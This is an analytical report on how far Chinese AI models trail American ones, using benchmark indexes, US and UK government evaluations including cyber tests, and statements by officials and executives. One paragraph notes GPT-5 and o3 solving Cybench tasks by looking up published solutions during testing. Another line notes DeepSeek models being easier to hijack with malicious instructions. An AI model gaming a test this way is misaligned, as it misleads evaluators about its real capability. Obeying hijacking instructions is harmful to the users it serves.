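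In September, Artificial Analysis changed the tests behind its ranking. It replaced a test of work in a computer's command line with a harder version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and added a test of office automation whose tasks are partly private. Fable 5's score fell to 50, Sol's to 47 and K3's to 44, so K3's gap with Fable 5 doubled from three points to six even though none of the models had changed. K3 did particularly badly on Terminal-Bench 4.0, completing only 13% of it. Newer American models had meanwhile moved ahead, with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scoring 53.

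Moonshot fixed that weakness within weeks. On 23 October it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it a score of 55 and ranks it fourth of all the models the company tracks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compares it with American companies' flagship models and places it behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At first only Moonshot served the model, but it promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and they are now on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

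The gain of 11 points over K3 was very uneven. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, sets out the results by test:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (research physics) | 23% | 25% |
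| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |

If all ten tests had equal weight, Terminal-Bench would account for about half of the 11 points. On the harder academic tests, K3.1 Pro improved by only 2 to 5 percentage points and stayed well behind Opus 5.5, which scored 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and 32% on CritPt. Moonshot's own figures show the same pattern. In them, K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on long coding projects, but it scored 38% on a scientific version of Terminal-Bench, where the American models scored 63% and 68%.

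K3.1 Pro also needs a lot of computation to reach its score. It produced 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to complete the index, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models. The index does not adjust for computation, so two models with the same score may need very different amounts of a developer's chip capacity.

On this index, K3.1 Pro lagged American models by less than two months at its launch. No American model had reached 55 when Artificial Analysis introduced the new tests in September, but Opus 5.5 had passed that level by 23 October. Opus 5.5 was the stronger model, so the true lag may have been somewhat longer.

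### The gap in December 2026

American developers moved ahead again in November. Their new releases included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which took second place on the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By 4 December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In October it had trailed Opus 5.5 by 3 points. Part of the increase may come from another change of tests, because Artificial Analysis was phasing in a new version of its index.

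American models passed K3.1 Pro's level on the Artificial Analysis index between September and late October, so the backward-looking gap in early December was between six weeks and three months. A wider gap in points does not change those dates. EconoTimes reports a similar time gap on another scale, the Progress Index, where K3.1 Pro matched an American model within 93 days.

The ECI is a better guide to broad capability, but the best Chinese model with a usable ECI score is still K3, at 157.3. American models passed that level in February or March, so K3 alone would put China nine to ten months behind on 5 December. That is an upper limit, since K3.1 Pro is clearly better than K3.

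K3.1 Pro's improvement on the ECI can only be estimated. K3 scores 44 on the September version of Artificial Analysis' index and 157.3 on the ECI, Fable 5 scores 50 and 162.5, and GPT-6 Astra scores 53 and 166, so one point on the first scale has corresponded to about one point on the second. If K3.1 Pro's whole gain on Artificial Analysis' index carried over, it would score about 168 on the ECI, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which led in mid-September, and the lag would be under three months. That is probably too generous, because much of the gain comes from one test and K3.1 Pro improved little in mathematics-like reasoning, which counts for more on the ECI. If half the gain carried over, K3.1 Pro would score about 163, roughly level with Fable 5, which came out almost six months before 5 December. Six months is therefore a reasonable central estimate of the lag in broad capability, though three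 or even eight would not be surprising.

The same estimate bears on scaling01's July forecast that a Chinese model would reach an ECI of 161 between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027. K3 was 3.7 points short. If just over a third of K3.1 Pro's gain carried over to the ECI, a Chinese model reached 161 in October, two months before the forecast range began. That would be six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose estimated score set the target, rather than the expected 11 months. Only an ECI score for K3.1 Pro or a successor can settle this. If K3.1 Pro scores below 161, a Chinese model could still reach the target within the forecast range.

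Forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, also expected a Chinese model to reach this level soon. They gave a 73% chance that one would score at least 160 by March 2027. In April, their average forecast for the arrival of an open model with the capabilities of Mythos Preview was around 15 December 2026, with a range of May 2026 to May 2028.

| Index | Date | Models compared | Gap |
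|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, US–China | 2023–2025 | Best from each country | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| ECI, open–closed | January 2023–October 2025 | Best open-weight model and best overall | 3 months, 7 points |
| ECI, open–closed | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight model and best overall | 4 months (6 by the strict rule), 8 points |
| ECI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
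| Arena, front-end coding | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 | K3 ahead by 48 points |
| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis | October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 | Under 2 months, 3 points |
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the top closed models | 1.5–3 months, 11–12 points |
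| ECI, estimated | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 | About 6 months |

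## Tests by the US and UK governments

Government testers have generally found longer lags than the Chinese developers' own results imply. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested about two. CAISI's British counterpart, UK AISI, has published an estimate only for computer security, a lag of four to seven months.

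The two institutes test American models without their system-level safeguards. They also keep some of their tasks unpublished so developers cannot train on them, but this means outsiders cannot repeat all of the work.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. On 30 September 2025, CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and computer security, where it solved over 20% more tasks.

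CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack with malicious instructions and more likely to repeat misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Those findings matter to a business choosing a model, but they don't show how long ago an American developer reached the same level of capability.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November, and CAISI published its scores in December alongside those of the earlier models. The scores are the percentage of tasks each model solved.

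| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (security) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (security) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
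| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. It gave no lag in months for either model, but the results in the table are consistent with a lag of roughly five months for K2 Thinking, longer in security and shorter in mathematics. K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5, then three months old, on seven of the eight benchmarks. It was better than Opus 4, then five and a half months old, at mathematics and graduate-level science, but worse at software and security.

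Models can solve public benchmark tasks by looking up the answers. In its records of what the models did, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by finding a published solution on the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did so. It found no such case among the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic models it checked, so in this instance the lookups inflated only American scores. Models may also have seen the answers during training, which is harder to detect because the records don't show it. Held-out tasks guard against both problems.

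### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 on 23 April 2026, and CAISI published its evaluation of the Pro version on 1 May. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It used nine benchmarks in five domains, giving each domain equal weight in the overall score and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. The shares in the last column below are calculated from these weights. The true shares may differ slightly because CAISI's chart of progress over time also uses some older benchmarks.

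| Benchmark | Domain | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% | 79% | 20% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 46% | 32% | 71% | 20% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 60% | 44% | 78% | 10% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 79% | 74% | 81% | 10% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% | 79% | 10% |
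| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% | 96% | 10% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% | 100% | 7% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% | 96% | 7% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% | 99% | 7% |

V4 was slightly better at mathematics than Opus 4.6, which had come out in February, and about level with it in science. V4 was five points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model repairs real faults in open-source software, and 14 to 17 points behind on three other tests. The first was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen. The second was PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, and in which the model rewrites a working program in another programming language. The third was CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 difficult security challenges.

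The near-tie in mathematics is weak evidence that V4 had caught up in that field. All three tests use problems for advanced high-school students, and every model solved at least 90% of them. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model, scored 90% to 93%.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 overall, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. The American model closest to V4 was GPT-5, released in August 2025, which gives the lag of about eight months. CAISI reports a 95% margin of error of 28 points for V4's score. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier gained about 460 points in the eight months to GPT-5.5, so 28 points correspond to only about two weeks of progress.

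That margin does not cover the choice of benchmarks, which affects the estimate far more. On ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, V4 averaged 41%, Opus 4.6 56% and GPT-5.5 76%. These three benchmarks have half of the total weight, and the eight-month figure depends on them. On the other six, V4 averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 87%. An estimate based only on those six would have put V4 less than three months behind.

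### Why DeepSeek's results looked better

DeepSeek's own report on V4 included results on a longer list of benchmarks, mostly public ones, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* gives the main figures. V4 Pro had the highest score in the comparison on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, with 93.5% against 88.8% for Opus 4.6. Its rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces was 3206, against 3168 for GPT-5.4. In one mathematics competition it scored 95.2%, against 97.7% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek also reported some poor results, including 57.9% on a test of factual recall where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%.

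CAISI concluded that, by DeepSeek's data, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek's engineers claimed less. In a passage that Willison quotes, they wrote that V4 fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, and that its development trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats this as broadly consistent with the usual estimate of seven months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the real gap felt longer. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore two to five months longer than DeepSeek's own, a smaller difference than the two-month figure suggests.

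Very little of the disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI comes from different scores on the same test. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek reported 90.1% and CAISI measured 90%. CAISI ran that comparison to rule out an error in its own setup. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI measured 74%, but CAISI's scores there tend to be lower than other testers' for every model because it uses a different agent program and a tighter limit on computation.

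Most of the difference comes from which tests each side used. A developer usually writes its report after seeing the results, so it can favour benchmarks that suit its model. It may also have spent months preparing the model for well-known benchmarks. CAISI states that it fixed its list of benchmarks beforehand. Its presentation was less neutral, since its chart contrasts DeepSeek's selection with tests on which V4 lagged, although the full table beside the chart includes those on which V4 did well.

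The drop on held-out tasks has two possible explanations, and CAISI's table cannot fully separate them. Chinese developers may tune their models to public benchmarks, or train them on material that contains the answers. Within software, V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public benchmark and by 16 on the unpublished one, which is the pattern this would produce. But PortBench also demands longer work than most repairs in SWE-Bench Verified, so V4 may simply be weaker at long jobs. CTF-Archive-Diamond supports the second explanation, because it is public and V4 did badly on it anyway. (Distillation, which can pass on some skills better than others, may also contribute.)

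DeepSeek did become more competitive on price. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance. In May 2026, V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and said its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. In its July assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found a much longer lag than Z.ai's comparison implied. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. In computer security it was similar to Opus 4.6, released about four months before GLM-5.2.

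GLM-5.2's detailed scores follow the same pattern as V4's. It was level with Opus 4.8 in mathematics and on GPQA-Diamond, but solved 75% of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 87% for Opus 4.8. On PortBench it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months for V4 in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June, but the two estimates used different tests. The benchmarks listed for GLM-5.2 don't include ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test, which had made up a fifth of V4's result and was one of its weakest areas. On the seven software, science and mathematics tests used for both models, their scores differ by about two points at most, which is within the margins of error. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only in security, scoring 39% on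 CTF-Archive-Diamond against V4's 32%. Yet CAISI matched it to an American model four months newer than the one it matched to V4. Some of the apparent progress probably comes from dropping ARC-AGI-2. A score for GLM-5.2 on that benchmark, or a new overall score for V4 without it, would show how much.

### The cyber tests

UK AISI has tested the security skills of frontier models since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which UK AISI chose as the open-weight models most likely to be in the lead.

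Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. A technically trained person with little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight require at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, both overall and at each of the four difficulty levels. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

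The other part measures whether a model can keep working through a long operation. In a simulated company network, the model has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI ran each model ten times and averaged the number of steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of security skills even when new.

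UK AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months. Only GLM-5.2 fits that range on both kinds of test; V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the long tests. UK AISI gives the long tests less weight because it has only a few networks to run them on. It also cannot tell whether a model that stops partway lacks the security skill for the next step or the ability to plan over many steps.

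In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The gap in security therefore seems to have narrowed by two or three months, at least for the best open model. UK AISI has not published the 2025 results in the same detail. It also warns that open models may not repeat the large jump American models made in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

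UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together within a week of its launch. On ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's public benchmark of 41 security tasks, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the benchmark's highest level on an average of 20 tasks, and K3 reached it on none. In the simulated network, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, K3 averaged 17 and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. K3 finished the whole sequence in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven.

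UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. The weights were not yet public, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so K3's overall security score comes from ExploitBench alone. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that they also did not name the American models behind the average. Without the names, readers cannot look up the models' release dates and convert the difference of 44 percentage points into months.

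CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, from two weeks earlier, can be used to estimate K3's lag in months. In that assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. K3 scored 32.2%, less than GPT-5.5, a model about three months older. K3 also did better than GLM-5.2, whose security skills matched those of Opus 4.6, then a little over five months old. K3 was therefore probably three to five months behind in security. It still scored less than half as much as the newest American models because American models improved very quickly between April and July. The estimate is approximate, partly because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports.

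### Models without a government test

UK AISI planned to run its full set of security tests on K3 once Moonshot published the weights. As of early December 2026, neither institute appears to have published a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and CAISI does not appear to have published an overall assessment of either K3 model. CAISI's latest estimate of the general lag is therefore the one for GLM-5.2, a model from June.

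A security test of K3.1 Pro would also be hard to interpret. Moonshot said at launch that it had reduced the model's offensive security abilities because of concern about AI-powered attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A low score could therefore reflect that decision rather than the limits of what Moonshot can build.

Developers, meanwhile, now claim full parity with American models. In its September report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek says its new small model scored 74.2% on the software benchmark Deep-SWE, compared with 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also claims the lead on two tests of office and agent work. Developer-reported scores also made V4 Pro look roughly level with American models in April, but CAISI then estimated that it was eight months behind. Until somebody tests the new model on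 held-out tasks, its reported scores should be treated as overstating its relative performance too, though perhaps by a different amount.

### Criticism of the government tests

Brand and Lambert (2026) published the most detailed criticism of the V4 evaluation in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models. They attribute V4's low overall score to the same three benchmarks, which they argue exaggerate the difference in capability. One of the three scores was partly estimated, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and used its statistical model to fill in the rest. Brand and Lambert add that the gap on Epoch's index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since R1.

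CAISI defends its estimate on the grounds that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and gave every domain the same weight. The advance commitment rules out picking tests because V4 failed them, but it doesn't make equal weights correct, since there is no inherent reason for abstract puzzles to count as much as all of mathematics. A reader who cares mainly about scientific questions can reasonably use a lag shorter than eight months, and one who cares about long, unfamiliar software jobs can use a longer one. UK AISI's results are a useful check on the estimated score. V4 was five months behind on short security tasks in UK AISI's tests and more than seven months behind on the long one, so its weakness in security was real, though CAISI may have overstated it.

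Another objection is that PortBench's tasks are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell if any are faulty or favor American models. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its methods. Publishing the tasks themselves would let developers train on them, which would make them useless as a test. The other benchmarks are less of a problem because anyone can download V4 or GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests.

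Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI runs models. CAISI gives each model the same simple program for using a computer and the same budget, which was 1 million tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. Text the model writes counts in full towards the budget, and text it reads counts for much less. Programmers use richer tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and AI developers train their models to work inside them. Brand and Lambert want testers to give each model the tools and instructions that suit it best. They note that translating a whole program into another programming language has looked impossible in tests with simple setups, although engineers have already used AI to move the large Bun project from one language to another.

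CAISI uses a fixed setup so that it can compare models. If each model had different tools, a tester could not tell whether a score was due to the model or its tools. But if some models need to write more before they reach an answer, a fixed budget puts them at a disadvantage, and DeepSeek attributes V4 Pro's best results to longer reasoning. CAISI does make some allowances, such as using a special instruction from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without it, the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

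UK AISI says that its setup probably slightly understates the best that open-weight models can do, because it did not tune its methods to them. When it raised the limit for each short task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. This is good evidence that tight budgets don't explain the lag in short security tasks. Nobody has published a similar check for PortBench. Brand and Lambert disagree about what better testing would probably show. Brand believes that open models are close to closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks that the closed models are further ahead.

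CAISI has also drawn suspicion because it belongs to the same department as the office that runs the export controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts its chart of a widening gap with Artificial Analysis' index, in which the gap had stayed fairly steady. It is not obvious which result would suit the department. A wide gap makes the controls look successful, but it also makes chip sales to China look less dangerous, and the department had relaxed the rules on the H200 that January.

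The best evidence that CAISI's measurements are sound is that they agree with UK AISI's. The two institutes tested GLM-5.2 on different security tasks, and both found that it matched Opus 4.6. CAISI also published results that favour Chinese developers, including V4's mathematics scores and low cost.

The Commerce Department's public statements went further than the evidence. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The newest model in that comparison was V3.1, and DeepSeek had released V3.2 the same week (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, 2025). In July 2026, Lutnick said the Kimi K3 assessment showed that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models." K3 did trail them on other indexes at the time, but the assessment covered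 only security skills, and UK AISI had warned that its security results support no conclusions about other abilities. Lutnick credited American innovators and technologists for the lead and did not mention his department's export controls.

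## Estimates by company leaders and officials

Executives and officials who put a number on the gap have mostly said three to nine months, close to what tests showed at the time. Vaguer statements, such as "nanoseconds behind" or ahead "by a lot", match the evidence less closely and better serve the speakers' interests. Some of these people know things that no benchmark can measure, such as how good their companies' unreleased models are, but nearly all have something to gain from how the public sees the gap.

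### American officials and Nvidia

David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave three estimates in 17 months. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, he said the United States was three to six months ahead (Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*). He reasoned that R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1, which he said was four months older. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1, but the full version came out in December 2024, less than seven weeks before R1.

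On 10 June 2025, Sacks again said that China was three to six months behind the US in AI (Alper 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House then explained that he meant AI models and that Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind (TrendForce, *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*). In June 2026, after leaving office, he put the American lead at six to nine months (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

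In both June interviews, Sacks warned that too much regulation of AI could make the United States lose its lead. That argument is stronger when the lead is short, so he had little reason to raise his estimate unless he believed the higher figure. Between the interviews, CAISI's tests had put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, and Sacks's estimate rose in line with that result.

On 5 November 2025, Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race. Later that day he softened this in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, 2025). He did not estimate the gap in months. By then, almost seven months after the release of OpenAI's o3, no Chinese model had outscored it on the ECI. Huang had recently failed to persuade the Trump administration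 to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington* (Combs, 2025). A month later, he said Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in AI chips (Fortune, 2025).

Huang sounded much calmer in July 2026, after Kimi K3 had cut the lag to about five months. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he called Chinese models excellent but saw "zero possibility" of China driving American companies out of business. This doesn't strictly contradict his earlier statement, which was about the current gap. But Nvidia's situation had changed. Investors had sold its shares for fear that cheap Chinese models would reduce demand for chips, and the administration was considering sanctions over models that copied American ones. Huang argued that free models would increase demand for chips and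 that American companies should be allowed to use them.

President Trump said in January 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot", while experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that China was just months behind. Epoch's index showed a lag of about nine months at the time, so both descriptions are defensible. Trump's administration had just made it easier to sell the H200 to China, a decision that is easier to justify if the American lead is large.

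### American developers and supporters of the controls

After K3's release, the heads of national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI discussed the gap on a podcast from Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said this view had stayed fairly constant as new Chinese models came out. OpenAI's Sasha Baker guessed about six months. Anthropic has publicly supported chip export controls since at least January 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about them. Chhabra coordinated technology policy towards China in the Biden White House, so the success of the controls reflects on his own work.

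Both estimates are higher than K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Unreleased models could explain much of the difference. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If the American models that K3 matched were also available to their developers six weeks before release, and Moonshot released K3 as soon as it was ready, the true lag was about six to seven months, which agrees with Baker's guess and the lower part of Chhabra's range. A nine-month lag would require longer delays before the American releases or a test on which K3 does worse.

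Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, also urged the United States to block Chinese access to the most advanced technology, in the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*. Defence Matters reports his estimate that Chinese models are only around seven months behind. His argument depends on the lag being short, because he wants banks, hospitals and power companies to prepare for a Chinese model that can find and exploit software flaws as well as Mythos Preview can.

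### Chinese developers

Several Chinese AI leaders discussed the gap at a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk published an abridged translation of the transcript as *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned against concluding from China's open-weight releases that it had overtaken the United States. He said the gap "might still be widening", because most American models were still closed. Epoch's scores support this claim, since the lag on the ECI grew from about four months to about nine during 2025.

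The moderator also asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin), then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called the question dangerous. When pressed, he put the probability at 20%, which he considered very optimistic. (The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives his answer as less than 20%.) Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability was "quite high". He said China quickly reproduces what others discover but needs better chipmaking machines and more people willing to take risks.

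Such odds can't be converted into a lag in months. Lin's 20% is compatible with a short lag, because a company that copies each advance quickly can stay three months behind for years and still have little chance of making the next one first.

In March 2025, Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese startup 01.AI and once headed Google China, told Reuters that China had previously been six to nine months behind the US in everything. After DeepSeek's progress, he thought China was probably three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in some specific areas. The News International carried the interview.

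DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months in its April 2026 report on V4. The company also described an internal test of agent work, which outsiders could not have run. DeepSeek said V4 Pro did better on this test than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, a model five months older than V4.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an investor meeting that China's biggest AI gap with the United States "lies in resources", according to minutes quoted in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. The meeting took place in May 2026, and a transcript leaked on 23 July (Trivium China, 2026, *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck*). Within days, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending its second fundraising round (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral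 posts*). The timing suggests that frank remarks about competition with the United States can harm a Chinese company, though DeepSeek may have had other reasons for the suspension.

These admissions of weakness went only partly against the speakers' interests, so they are less credible than such admissions usually are. Liang was speaking to investors, and a shortage of computing power is a reason to give a company money. The moderator in Beijing ended the discussion by calling for more capital and computing power for Chinese AI. However, Liang put up 40% of DeepSeek's 50-billion-yuan first round himself, according to Momentum Works, so he shared the risk he was asking others to take.

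| Speaker | Date | Estimate | What was compared | Interest | Position on the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, White House | January and June 2025 | US 3–6 months ahead | Models | Lighter AI regulation | Defends Trump's China policy against harder-line critics |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | March 2025 | China 3 months behind in some areas, ahead in others | Particular technologies | Runs a Chinese AI company | None stated |
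| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2025 | China "nanoseconds" behind | AI in general | Sells AI chips | Wants to sell more to China |
| Tang Jie, Z.ai | January 2026 | Gap may be widening | Chinese open models and American closed ones | Needs capital and chips | None stated |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | January 2026 | 20% chance of a Chinese leader in 3–5 years | Leading companies | Needs chips for Qwen | None stated |
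| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | January 2026 | "Quite high" chance of the same | Leading companies | Builds Tencent's models | None stated |
| Donald Trump | January 2026 | US ahead "by a lot" | AI in general | Credit for the lead | Relaxed them for the H200, kept them for Blackwell |
| DeepSeek's engineers | April 2026 | China 3–6 months behind | V4 and the best American models | Reputation of their own model | None stated |
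| Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | 2026, after Mythos Preview | China about 7 months behind | Models | Wants stronger defences | Wants them tighter |
| David Sacks, out of office | June 2026 | US 6–9 months ahead | The two countries | Lighter AI regulation | As before |
| Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic | Summer 2026 | US 6–9 months ahead | Frontier models | Competes with Chinese developers | Wants them tighter |
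| Sasha Baker, OpenAI | Summer 2026 | US about 6 months ahead | Frontier models | Competes with Chinese developers | None stated |

### Stated and measured gaps

The next table compares the main statements with test results from about the same time. The measured lags for March and November 2025 are based on the release dates of the American models that scored closest to the best Chinese model.

| Date | Stated gap | Measured gap |
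|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sacks: 3–6 months | About 4 months (ECI), or under 7 weeks if R1 equalled the full o1 |
| March 2025 | Lee: about 3 months in some areas | 3–6 months (ECI) |
| June 2025 | Sacks: 3–6 months | About 4 months in July (ECI) |
| November 2025 | Huang: "nanoseconds" | About 7 months (ECI) |
| January 2026 | Tang: perhaps widening; Trump: "by a lot" | About 9 months and growing (ECI) |
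| April 2026 | DeepSeek: 3–6 months | 8 months for V4 (CAISI), 5 for Kimi K2.6 (ECI) |
| June 2026 | Sacks: 6–9 months | 6 months for GLM-5.2 (CAISI) |
| Summer 2026 | Chhabra: 6–9 months; Baker: about 6 | 4.4–5.3 months for K3 (ECI) |

Most of the estimates are within a month or two of a measured value. Huang's "nanoseconds" remark is the clearest exception, though it is a figure of speech.

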